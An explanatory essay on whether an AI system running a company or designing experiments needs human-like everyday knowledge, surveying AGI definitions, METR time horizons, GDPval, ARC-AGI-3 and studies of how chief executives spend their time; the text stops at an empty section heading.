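# What an AI chief executive or scientist's assistant would need to do, and whether it needs human-like knowledge of the world

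## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that is competent across a wide range of tasks, but definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while other people judge a system by how closely it resembles a person. Many of the questions that people put to such systems concern things nearly everyone learns by living in the world, such as how objects move, what they feel like and what happens when somebody drops them. Companies and laboratories, however, want AI to run organisations, design experiments and eventually solve problems that nobody has solved. People disagree about whether AI needs this everyday knowledge for that work.

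In an invented case, a hospital asks an AI assistant to plan a trial of a new blood-pressure drug. The assistant proposes a placebo group, assigns patients at random, works out how many patients the trial needs, and sets the conditions for stopping early before the trial begins. Two statisticians check the plan and find no errors. Then a nurse asks what happens if she tilts a cup of coffee that is full to the brim, and the assistant wrongly replies that the coffee stays in until the cup is about halfway over. Should that mistake change what the hospital thinks of the trial plan?

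If a human statistician gave that answer, the hospital would suspect illness, a joke, or that somebody else wrote the plan, because everyone who becomes a statistician has already handled thousands of cups. An AI system learns from different material in a different order, so it may be able to plan a trial without understanding cups. The wrong answer might then have no bearing on the plan. Or the assistant might have pieced the plan together from published trials that resembled this one, and would go just as badly wrong on a trial that resembled none of them. The misunderstanding could also affect the plan directly if the drug is a liquid that patients will drink from a cup at home. The plan may then contain a dosing error that no check of the statistics would catch.

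### Knowing that and knowing how

*Everyday perceptual knowledge* is the facts people learn by seeing, hearing, touching and handling things. For example, a full cup spills at a slight tilt, and a phone on a table moves along when someone pushes the table. *Other knowledge* is what people learn mostly through language and records, such as the dose at which a drug harms the liver, last year's accounts, and what the law requires of a consent form. *Practical competence* is the ability to reliably get a wanted result, whatever knowledge or method one uses. The hospital needs practical competence at designing trials, and the nurse's question tested everyday perceptual knowledge.

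The distinction between knowledge and competence comes mostly from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) separated knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. For example, someone who can recite every principle of chess may still lose to a player who can state none of them. Ryle was attacking the view that acting intelligently means consulting a rule or a fact and then applying it. His main argument was that this view leads to an infinite regress. A person can consult a rule well or badly, since she may pick the wrong rule or apply the right one stupidly. If consulting a rule well required consulting a second rule, consulting the second well would require a third, and she would never act. Some intelligent action must therefore begin without consulting anything first, and Ryle concluded that knowing how cannot be reduced to knowing facts.

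AI systems have given a clear example of the gap Ryle had in mind between stating a step and taking it. In a conversation recorded around spring 2025, Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, discussed how Anthropic's model Claude played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude could probably have told a stuck player where to go, because the internet has so many walkthroughs of the game, but it needed something like 72 hours to get out of one cave when it played. Barnett had seen the same problem with Operator, an OpenAI system that uses a web browser. It kept returning to the same pages, and could miss the button for the next page if the button did not say "next", although he thought a language model would have given a sensible answer to anyone who asked where to click. Newer systems handle web pages far better.

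Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that is not sharp. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride, and grasps this fact in a practical manner. Critics answer that grasping a fact "in a practical manner" is just the skill Ryle described. The distinction also blurs in office work, because much of that work consists of writing. An assistant that can state correctly what a trial should do has done much of the planning, whereas describing how to ride a bicycle is not riding it. Factual knowledge is therefore enough for much of the statistician's job, but for less of the job of the hospital's director, who has to get several hundred people to do something. Even the statistician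 relies on some *tacit knowledge*, skill that practitioners have but cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which patients will drop out.

### Models, agents and the tests people give them

A *language model* is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to give useful answers. A *multimodal* model also takes in images, and sometimes sound, so it can learn some facts about cups from pictures of cups.

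An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. A language model on its own would write out a trial plan, while an agent could look up earlier trials, run the sample-size calculation, notice an implausible result and correct the input. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software among the computer tasks Astra can do. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

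The model only produces output. The software around it, the *harness*, turns that output into clicks and commands, feeds back the results, and supplies memory and instructions. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a score measures the two together. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore tries out harnesses (it calls them scaffolds) on a small practice set before it measures a model.

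A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once AI systems score very well on one, researchers call it saturated and build a harder one, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 newsletter essay from Second Thoughts, notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks, which is a reason for caution about high scores in general.

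A *simulation* is a program that imitates some part of the world, such as a shop with its customers or a liquid in a vessel. Testers use simulations to watch an agent run a business for a year without risking anyone's money. An agent can also use them itself. If the hospital's assistant can't answer the nurse from memory, it might simulate the liquid and get the answer right, which would be enough for someone who only needs the result.

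### What turns on the answer

If trial design and management depend on everyday perceptual knowledge, questions about cups and tables are a good early indicator, and a system that fails them is not ready for the work. If the dependence is weak, a system could fail those questions and still do the work, and we would learn more from observing agents on long pieces of real work. In either case, a system could answer every question about cups correctly and still lose track of a project within a week.

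Forecasts of large economic effects depend on the same point. In a 2025 conversation between Erdil and Barnett, Barnett's median forecast was that economic growth would exceed 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil's was about 35 years. Erdil accepted that AI had advanced enormously in mathematics, faster than he had predicted. He gave this little weight because mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, and most jobs require adapting plans when circumstances change and doing simple tasks competently.

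Erdil expected those ordinary abilities to come slowly. His argument follows from Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find effortless is often the hardest thing to build into a machine. Human chess players differ so much in skill that programs needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to go from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. This wide range suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. People differ far less in how well they handle a fork or a screwdriver, which suggests that evolution optimised them hard for it and that machines have further to go. Erdil called this a tendency with counterexamples. Even where it holds, it predicts only that everyday abilities will arrive late, not that a manager's or a scientist's work has to wait for them.

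An AI system's odd failures, such as a mistake about a coffee cup, are reassuring only if they have the same source as the abilities people fear. People take comfort in them because a system that makes such mistakes seems unlikely to take anybody's job or do serious harm. If the sources differ, an assistant that is wrong about cups may be as good at designing a dangerous experiment as a useful one.

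### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's *time horizon* is a direct attempt to measure practical competence. METR's researchers proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that one can write as

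$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* the agent's chance of success, and *b* the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and much shorter when *b* is small.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent takes, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the measure concerns work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.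 METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with a lack of skill or knowledge for single steps. To the extent that this still holds, a quiz about single facts, on cups or anything else, tests the part of the work that agents were already good at.

In early 2025 the best models had horizons of under two hours, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. To locate a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Its earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting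 harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update that uses much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier figures, which were in hours.

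The update also includes a few tasks that no program can score. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. However, Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

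Outside checks support the trend better than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

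A one-week horizon on METR's tasks also represents much less than a week of someone's job. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who lacks a regular employee's background. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates agents' success rates on real research tasks inside the company. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Applying METR's formula to the October figures, with three and six hours as midpoints, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour.

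The author and investor Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gets a similar result from OpenAI's data after adjusting for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks: 16 minutes at 80% success, with nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Some of that gap comes from the choice of people used to time the tasks. As Naam acknowledges, a specialist may do a task up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled testers. Correcting for a full tenfold difference still leaves a factor of three or four, most likely because real work is untidy. Success at OpenAI also varied widely with the kind of task. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

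## Defining general AI by the work it does or by its likeness to a person

Whether an AI system counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. A *task-focused definition* of AGI judges a system by the work it can do, whatever its inner workings, while a *human-like definition* judges it by how closely its abilities match a person's. The hospital's assistant, which plans a sound trial but gets the coffee cup wrong, could do well by the task-focused definition and badly by the human-like one. Some researchers prefer to judge a system by how quickly it learns or how many different environments it can cope with.

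### Definitions by the work a system does

The best-known task-focused definition is in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify whether to count work by hours, wages or number of occupations, or whether physical work counts. In *Position*, a review of nine definitions of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suspect that OpenAI does not mean to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

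Surveys of experts usually use a stricter standard. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their combined forecast, from late 2023, gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast reached 50% only in 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so much of that 69-year gap must come from the wording.

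In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined *transformative AI* by its consequences, as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. People can be sure that a system meets this definition only after the change has begun, so in 2021 Karnofsky described a kind of system that he thought would be enough to cause such a change. He called it PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It would do essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. He argued that because people could copy it, the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people, and discoveries that made the copies cheaper or better would lead to still more discoveries. He thought PASTA might well be narrower than AGI, since it would need only the abilities that research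 uses.

### Two measures of paid work

OpenAI built a benchmark, GDPval, to measure how close models are to doing paid work. Professionals with 14 years' experience on average wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, which span 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP (Patwardhan and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's document, spreadsheet or slides with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work at least as good. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in September 2025, at 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4.

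*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the same autumn, reported very different results. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed in fields such as architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. Agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

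Part of this gap arises because GDPval tasks are shorter, taking a professional about seven hours on average. GDPval also supplies the relevant context in the prompt and mostly covers work on documents. Many of the freelance projects produce something to look at or listen to, such as a building model or a video, and an agent that cannot inspect its own work well will deliver faulty work. A chief executive's output consists mostly of words and decisions, so GDPval is closer to that job in form. The Remote Labor Index is closer in another respect, because it requires complete projects and a chief executive also has to see work through to the end. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so the 2.5% is no guide to what they can do now. The two results still show that scores on "economically valuable work" depend heavily on how testers divide the work into tasks.

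### Definitions by likeness to a person

Alan Turing proposed the oldest test of likeness in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then must decide which is the person. Turing noticed that the machine would have to hide some of its strengths, since quick and faultless arithmetic would give it away. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with five-minute conversations, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The researchers had told the model to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, judges took it for the human about half as often, although the instruction can't have made it better at any job.

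Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, proposed the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Unlike Turing's game, it directly tests everyday perceptual knowledge and the ability to use a body.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed human-like definition. It defines AGI as an AI that can match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tend to do well. It gives each domain 10 points and specifies tasks and pass marks for the abilities within it. Under this definition, a system that scores 100 points is an AGI.

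| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points that text alone can't earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 |
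| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **35** |

A text-only system clearly can't get 30 of the points. The vision and hearing domains are worth 20 together, eight of the ten working memory points are for holding pictures, sounds or combinations of the two in mind, and two of the reasoning points are for visual pattern puzzles. The remaining five points in the last column are for recalling a film, recalling a diagram, naming objects in a slideshow, sketching, and moving a mouse pointer. A lenient examiner might find a way to test one or two of these in text.

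Everyday perceptual knowledge, by contrast, counts for very little of the score. The nurse's question about the cup belongs under "commonsense", which is worth 2 points out of 100 and also covers morals and familiar routines such as boarding a plane. To earn both points, a system has to score above 85% on a set of written questions about handling physical objects and above 80% on a set about ordinary moral judgements. GPT-4 already had both in 2023. A system also needs physical understanding for small parts of the vision score, where it must recognise physically impossible events in videos and choose the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 16 were for seeing, hearing and holding images or sounds in mind, and 10 were for storing new memories.

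These scores are old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the original table. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) covers newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but it uses 17 other benchmarks, so its figures can't extend the series.

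That paper also objects to adding up the points, because strong domains then make up for weak ones. It proposes a family of averages that penalise unevenness to different degrees. One such average, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be seriously impaired, and advise reporting all ten scores along with the total.

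### Definitions by learning and adaptation

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people or jobs. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and in which the total reward is limited, and μ is one of them. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2 to the power of minus *K*(μ) gives simple environments far more weight than complex ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of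 about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent scores highly if it collects a lot of reward in many environments, especially simple ones.

Nobody can calculate this number, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces something. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. A real company would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so even managing it perfectly would add almost nothing to the sum.

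François Chollet, the AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form,

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

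If two programs learn to play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, provided it didn't start with more built-in knowledge.

The foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures something close to this. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it consists of 135 turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to find out by acting what the rules are and what counts as winning. People who had never seen the games solved all of them. For each game, the standard of comparison is the second-best of ten first-time human players, and the score on a level is

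$$s = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where *h* is the number of actions that player took and *a* the number the AI took. Reasoning between actions is free. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for the level, even though it finished it. An overall score of 62.7% could therefore mean that an AI solved everything with about a quarter more actions than the human, or that it matched the human on most levels and failed on the rest.

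Every model scored below 1% at the launch. Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months later, at 7.8%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a "provider adapter" harness. With the provider adapter, Astra beat the human standard on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average.

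People have long worried about how much of the credit for results on this test belongs to the harness. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written a custom harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game, so the strategy had come from those people. Astra's adapter covered the whole benchmark, which a harness tailored to one game could not have done. But rival developers can't use the adapter, so only the 62.7% score allows a fair comparison of models. A company that wants to use Astra with OpenAI's software has reason to consider the higher score too.

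Chollet said at the launch that any rapid improvement in these scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement took six months, but the foundation still denies that a perfect score would prove AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* presents the games as a minimal combination of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. Astra's result is good evidence against the suspicion that a model can only piece together solutions it has seen before. It's weaker evidence about management or clinical research, where an action may take a year to show its effect and nobody can start over.

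### Levels, and the case against generality

Morris and colleagues separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do, which most definitions combine. They grade performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each grade has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were only "emerging AGI", one grade below competent, because they wrote short essays well but were poor at mathematics and factual accuracy.

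Morris and colleagues count a system as general if it reaches a given level of performance on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and asking a person for help when needed. The ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but they don't require it. They also say that a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, which is closer to defining general AI by its work than by its likeness to a person. However, they allow that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks depend on.

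*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for abandoning generality altogether. It claims that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Even the world's best chess player, for example, is bad at chess by the standards of a fairly simple program. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has replied that human brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with limited time and memory people can handle only a tiny part of what is computable.

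Their alternative, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, is a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Yann LeCun, a co-author, has long argued that AI should learn from the senses as well as from text, and the paper recommends that systems learn models of the world from unlabelled data.

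The paper does not specify what makes a task useful, and it provides no test. Speed of learning is also misleading unless one accounts for what a system already knew, as Chollet does, because a system that has practised similar tasks will seem to learn fast. The paper's case against rival definitions is uneven too. It dismisses Legg and Hutter's as unachievable because of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats all others on every problem. But that theorem weights all possible problems equally, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments much more weight, so an agent can do better than others on average.

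### Scoring a text-only chief executive

Suppose a company appoints an AI system as its chief executive. The system reads reports, messages and meeting transcripts, and answers in writing. It has no camera, microphone or body. After ten years, the board, the staff and the company's rivals all agree that no human could have done the job better. Each of the definitions above can be applied to this system, with very different results.

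| Definition | Verdict on the text-only chief executive | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI on this evidence: one occupation is not most work | How much paid work can AI take over? |
| High-level machine intelligence | No: it can't do every task | When could people stop working? |
| Transformative AI | Depends on what happens once many companies use it | How much will society change? |
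| PASTA | No, unless it can also do the research | When might discovery speed up? |
| Turing test | Probably a pass, if it can also chat like a person | Can people tell it from a human? |
| Coffee test | Fail | Can it act in an unfamiliar place? |
| Ten-domain score | 65 to 70 at most, possibly under 60 | Which human abilities does it lack? |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Unknown, and the job adds almost nothing | What would ideal intelligence be in theory? |
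| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Depends on how much training it needed | Will it cope with unfamiliar problems? |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman at one job; general only if it does most cognitive tasks | How far has AI come, and what risks does that bring? |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | No, unless it can quickly learn everything else | How fast can it take on new work? |

The ceiling of 65 to 70 on the ten-domain score assumes that the system earns every point available through text, including those for competition mathematics, which few chief executives could earn. The system may score lower because examiners test long-term storage in a new session with external tools switched off. A system that has run a company for ten years by keeping excellent notes in files might score zero on that test, and its total would then fall below 60, close to GPT-5's. If the domain scores were combined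 with a geometric mean, that zero would make the total zero, even if the system were the best chief executive in the world.

Such an AI may be impossible to build. Someone who thinks managers need to have seen and handled things will deny that a text-only system could ever do the job perfectly. But that is a claim about what the job requires, and choosing a definition can't settle it.

### What each approach gets wrong

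Economic value depends on more than intelligence. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The value of work also shifts with prices and technology. Around 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines now do most of what those people did, but a combine harvester is not generally intelligent. If AI makes some kind of work very cheap, that work becomes a smaller part of the economy, and a standard for AGI based on economic value changes too. Morris and colleagues add that a capable system may produce no value for legal or social reasons, and that economic measures miss abilities nobody pays for directly. One of their examples is emotional intelligence, which might still count indirectly because it helps someone succeed as a chief executive.

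Most of these objections matter little to someone choosing an assistant. A hospital that needs a trial plan doesn't have to know whether a mind produced it. But a definition that covers "most" work is too coarse for the hospital, because a system could meet it and still be bad at planning trials.

Likeness to a person has a different weakness, in that it doesn't predict usefulness very well. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to go together. People who do well on vocabulary, for example, also tend to do well on number puzzles. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that this pattern has weakened in AI. On a set of four benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. The paper also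 reports that ranking models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires failed to reproduce their ranking by behaviour on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These questionnaires test attitudes rather than abilities, so the result bears on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests only by analogy. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning tests may not predict an AI's other abilities as they do a person's, which is one reason they give all ten domains equal weight.

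A blind chief executive is a simpler counterexample. She would lose all the points for vision and several for memory, yet she can still run a company. Her case shows that the job doesn't require sight, but it doesn't show that someone could do it without any senses, because she has spent a lifetime touching and hearing things.

The human-like approach can help an employer by testing abilities that job descriptions leave out because every applicant has them. No advertisement for a chief executive asks for the ability to remember last week's meeting, but GPT-5 scored zero on that kind of ability. A list that psychologists drew up for other purposes can reveal such gaps, which an employer would not think to check. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes in the definition's favour that its ten domains are fixed in advance, so nobody can declare success by picking the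 tests on which a system excels. The paper also notes that the definition leaves out autonomous action, which a chief executive needs in order to notice problems that nobody has raised, and doesn't specify whether performing only when prompted is enough.

The two approaches differ most in how they treat workarounds. An AI can make up for poor memory by rereading its files, and for unreliable facts by searching the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and consider them misleading because they hide a missing ability. Under a task-focused definition they are good methods, just as a manager's diary and secretary are. Which view is right for a given job depends on whether the workaround works well enough for that job. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2025 that rereading would fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Since then, agents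 have completed some self-contained tasks that take a person about a week, so notes and long contexts have worked on longer tasks than that prediction suggests. No one has tested an agent on anything close to running a company for ten years.

It makes sense to judge whether a system could run an organisation or design experiments by a task-focused definition, applied to that job alone. The ten-domain profile is also useful as a checklist of abilities that people take for granted, and ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how a system will behave when the job changes. None of the three can replace a detailed account of what the job requires.

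## What running a company demands, and how AI systems have done at it

Most of what researchers know about chief executives' work comes from following them around or logging their diaries. The job consists mainly of conversations and interruptions, with few long stretches of quiet analysis.

### What chief executives do

For *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), Henry Mintzberg followed five American chief executives for a week each and found their work much more fragmented than the planning, organising, coordinating and controlling described in management textbooks. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. They spent 78% of their time talking. They responded immediately to only two of the 40 routine reports they received in those five weeks. They preferred phone calls, gossip and hearsay, because such news arrives early. An executive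 who hears that her biggest customer has been playing golf with a competitor can act before the sales figures fall.

Mintzberg sorted an executive's work into ten roles. An executive is a figurehead at ceremonies, leads the staff, and keeps up contacts outside the company. She monitors what is going on, passes information to staff, and speaks for the company to outsiders. She also starts changes, handles disturbances, allocates resources, and negotiates. Mintzberg concluded that much of a company's strategic information is in its managers' heads and not in its files. So an AI executive that read every company document would still miss a lot. Meeting transcripts would supply some of it, though people may share less gossip when a machine is taking notes.

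"How CEOs Manage Time" (2018), by Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School, reports on 27 chief executives whose assistants logged their bosses' time in 15-minute blocks for 13 weeks, about 60,000 hours in all. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in meetings. Face-to-face contact took up 61% of their working time and electronic communication 24%. They spent 36% of their working time reacting to events and only 3% with customers. Most of them ran very large companies, so founders of small firms probably divide their time differently.

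In "CEO Behavior and Firm Performance" (2020), Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat, Stephen Hansen and Raffaella Sadun examined whether the way chief executives spend their time is linked to how well their firms do. They used a week of diaries from each of 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries. An algorithm placed each executive on a scale between two patterns of behaviour. "Managers" visited plants and met production staff or suppliers one at a time, while "leaders" spent more time with other senior executives, in meetings that brought several departments together. Firms whose executives were one standard deviation closer to the leader end had about 7% higher sales, after allowing for differences such as the number of employees. The gain appeared only about three years after the executive was appointed, which makes it less likely that the link arises because successful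 firms hire leader-type executives.

Executives see and handle things on plant visits, so this result counts slightly against the idea that a firm succeeds because its executive perceives the factory herself. It's only a correlation, however, and somebody else at those firms was presumably visiting the plants. Bandiera and colleagues also didn't think that every firm needs a leader. They estimated that about 17% of firms had the wrong type of executive, because leaders were scarce.

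These studies suggest that a chief executive has to set priorities, because unexpected events will otherwise fill the week, and allocate money to projects whose results arrive months later. She has to negotiate, and to read weak signals such as a rumour or a change in a customer's tone. She also has to judge people, which includes deciding whom to hire, whom to believe, and who is trying to get something out of her. None of the studies mentions that she must know which meetings she attended, since every human executive does, but AI agents have failed at that too.

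### An executive who only works remotely

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a demanding version of the job to illustrate what he means by future AGI. In his example, someone gives an AI seed capital and asks it to found a company, and it does so as skilfully as the most competent and experienced human chief executive who works only remotely. People could run millions of copies at once, at ten cents an hour each.

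A remote-only job excludes handshakes, factory tours, ceremonies and dinners. It also excludes the in-person setting in which executives spent 61% of their working time, although many of those conversations can take place over video. The job still draws on everyday perceptual knowledge. The best remote executive in the world has sat on wobbly chairs, waited for late parcels and watched people's faces when they were hiding something. If her company sells furniture, she'll use this experience without noticing. Byrnes's specification requires an AI to match her results but leaves open whether it needs her background. An AI founder could pay someone to test the chairs, but it would first have to realise that they needed testing.

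Founding a company is also harder than taking one over, because the founder must decide what to sell and to whom before there are any records to analyse.

### Simulated companies

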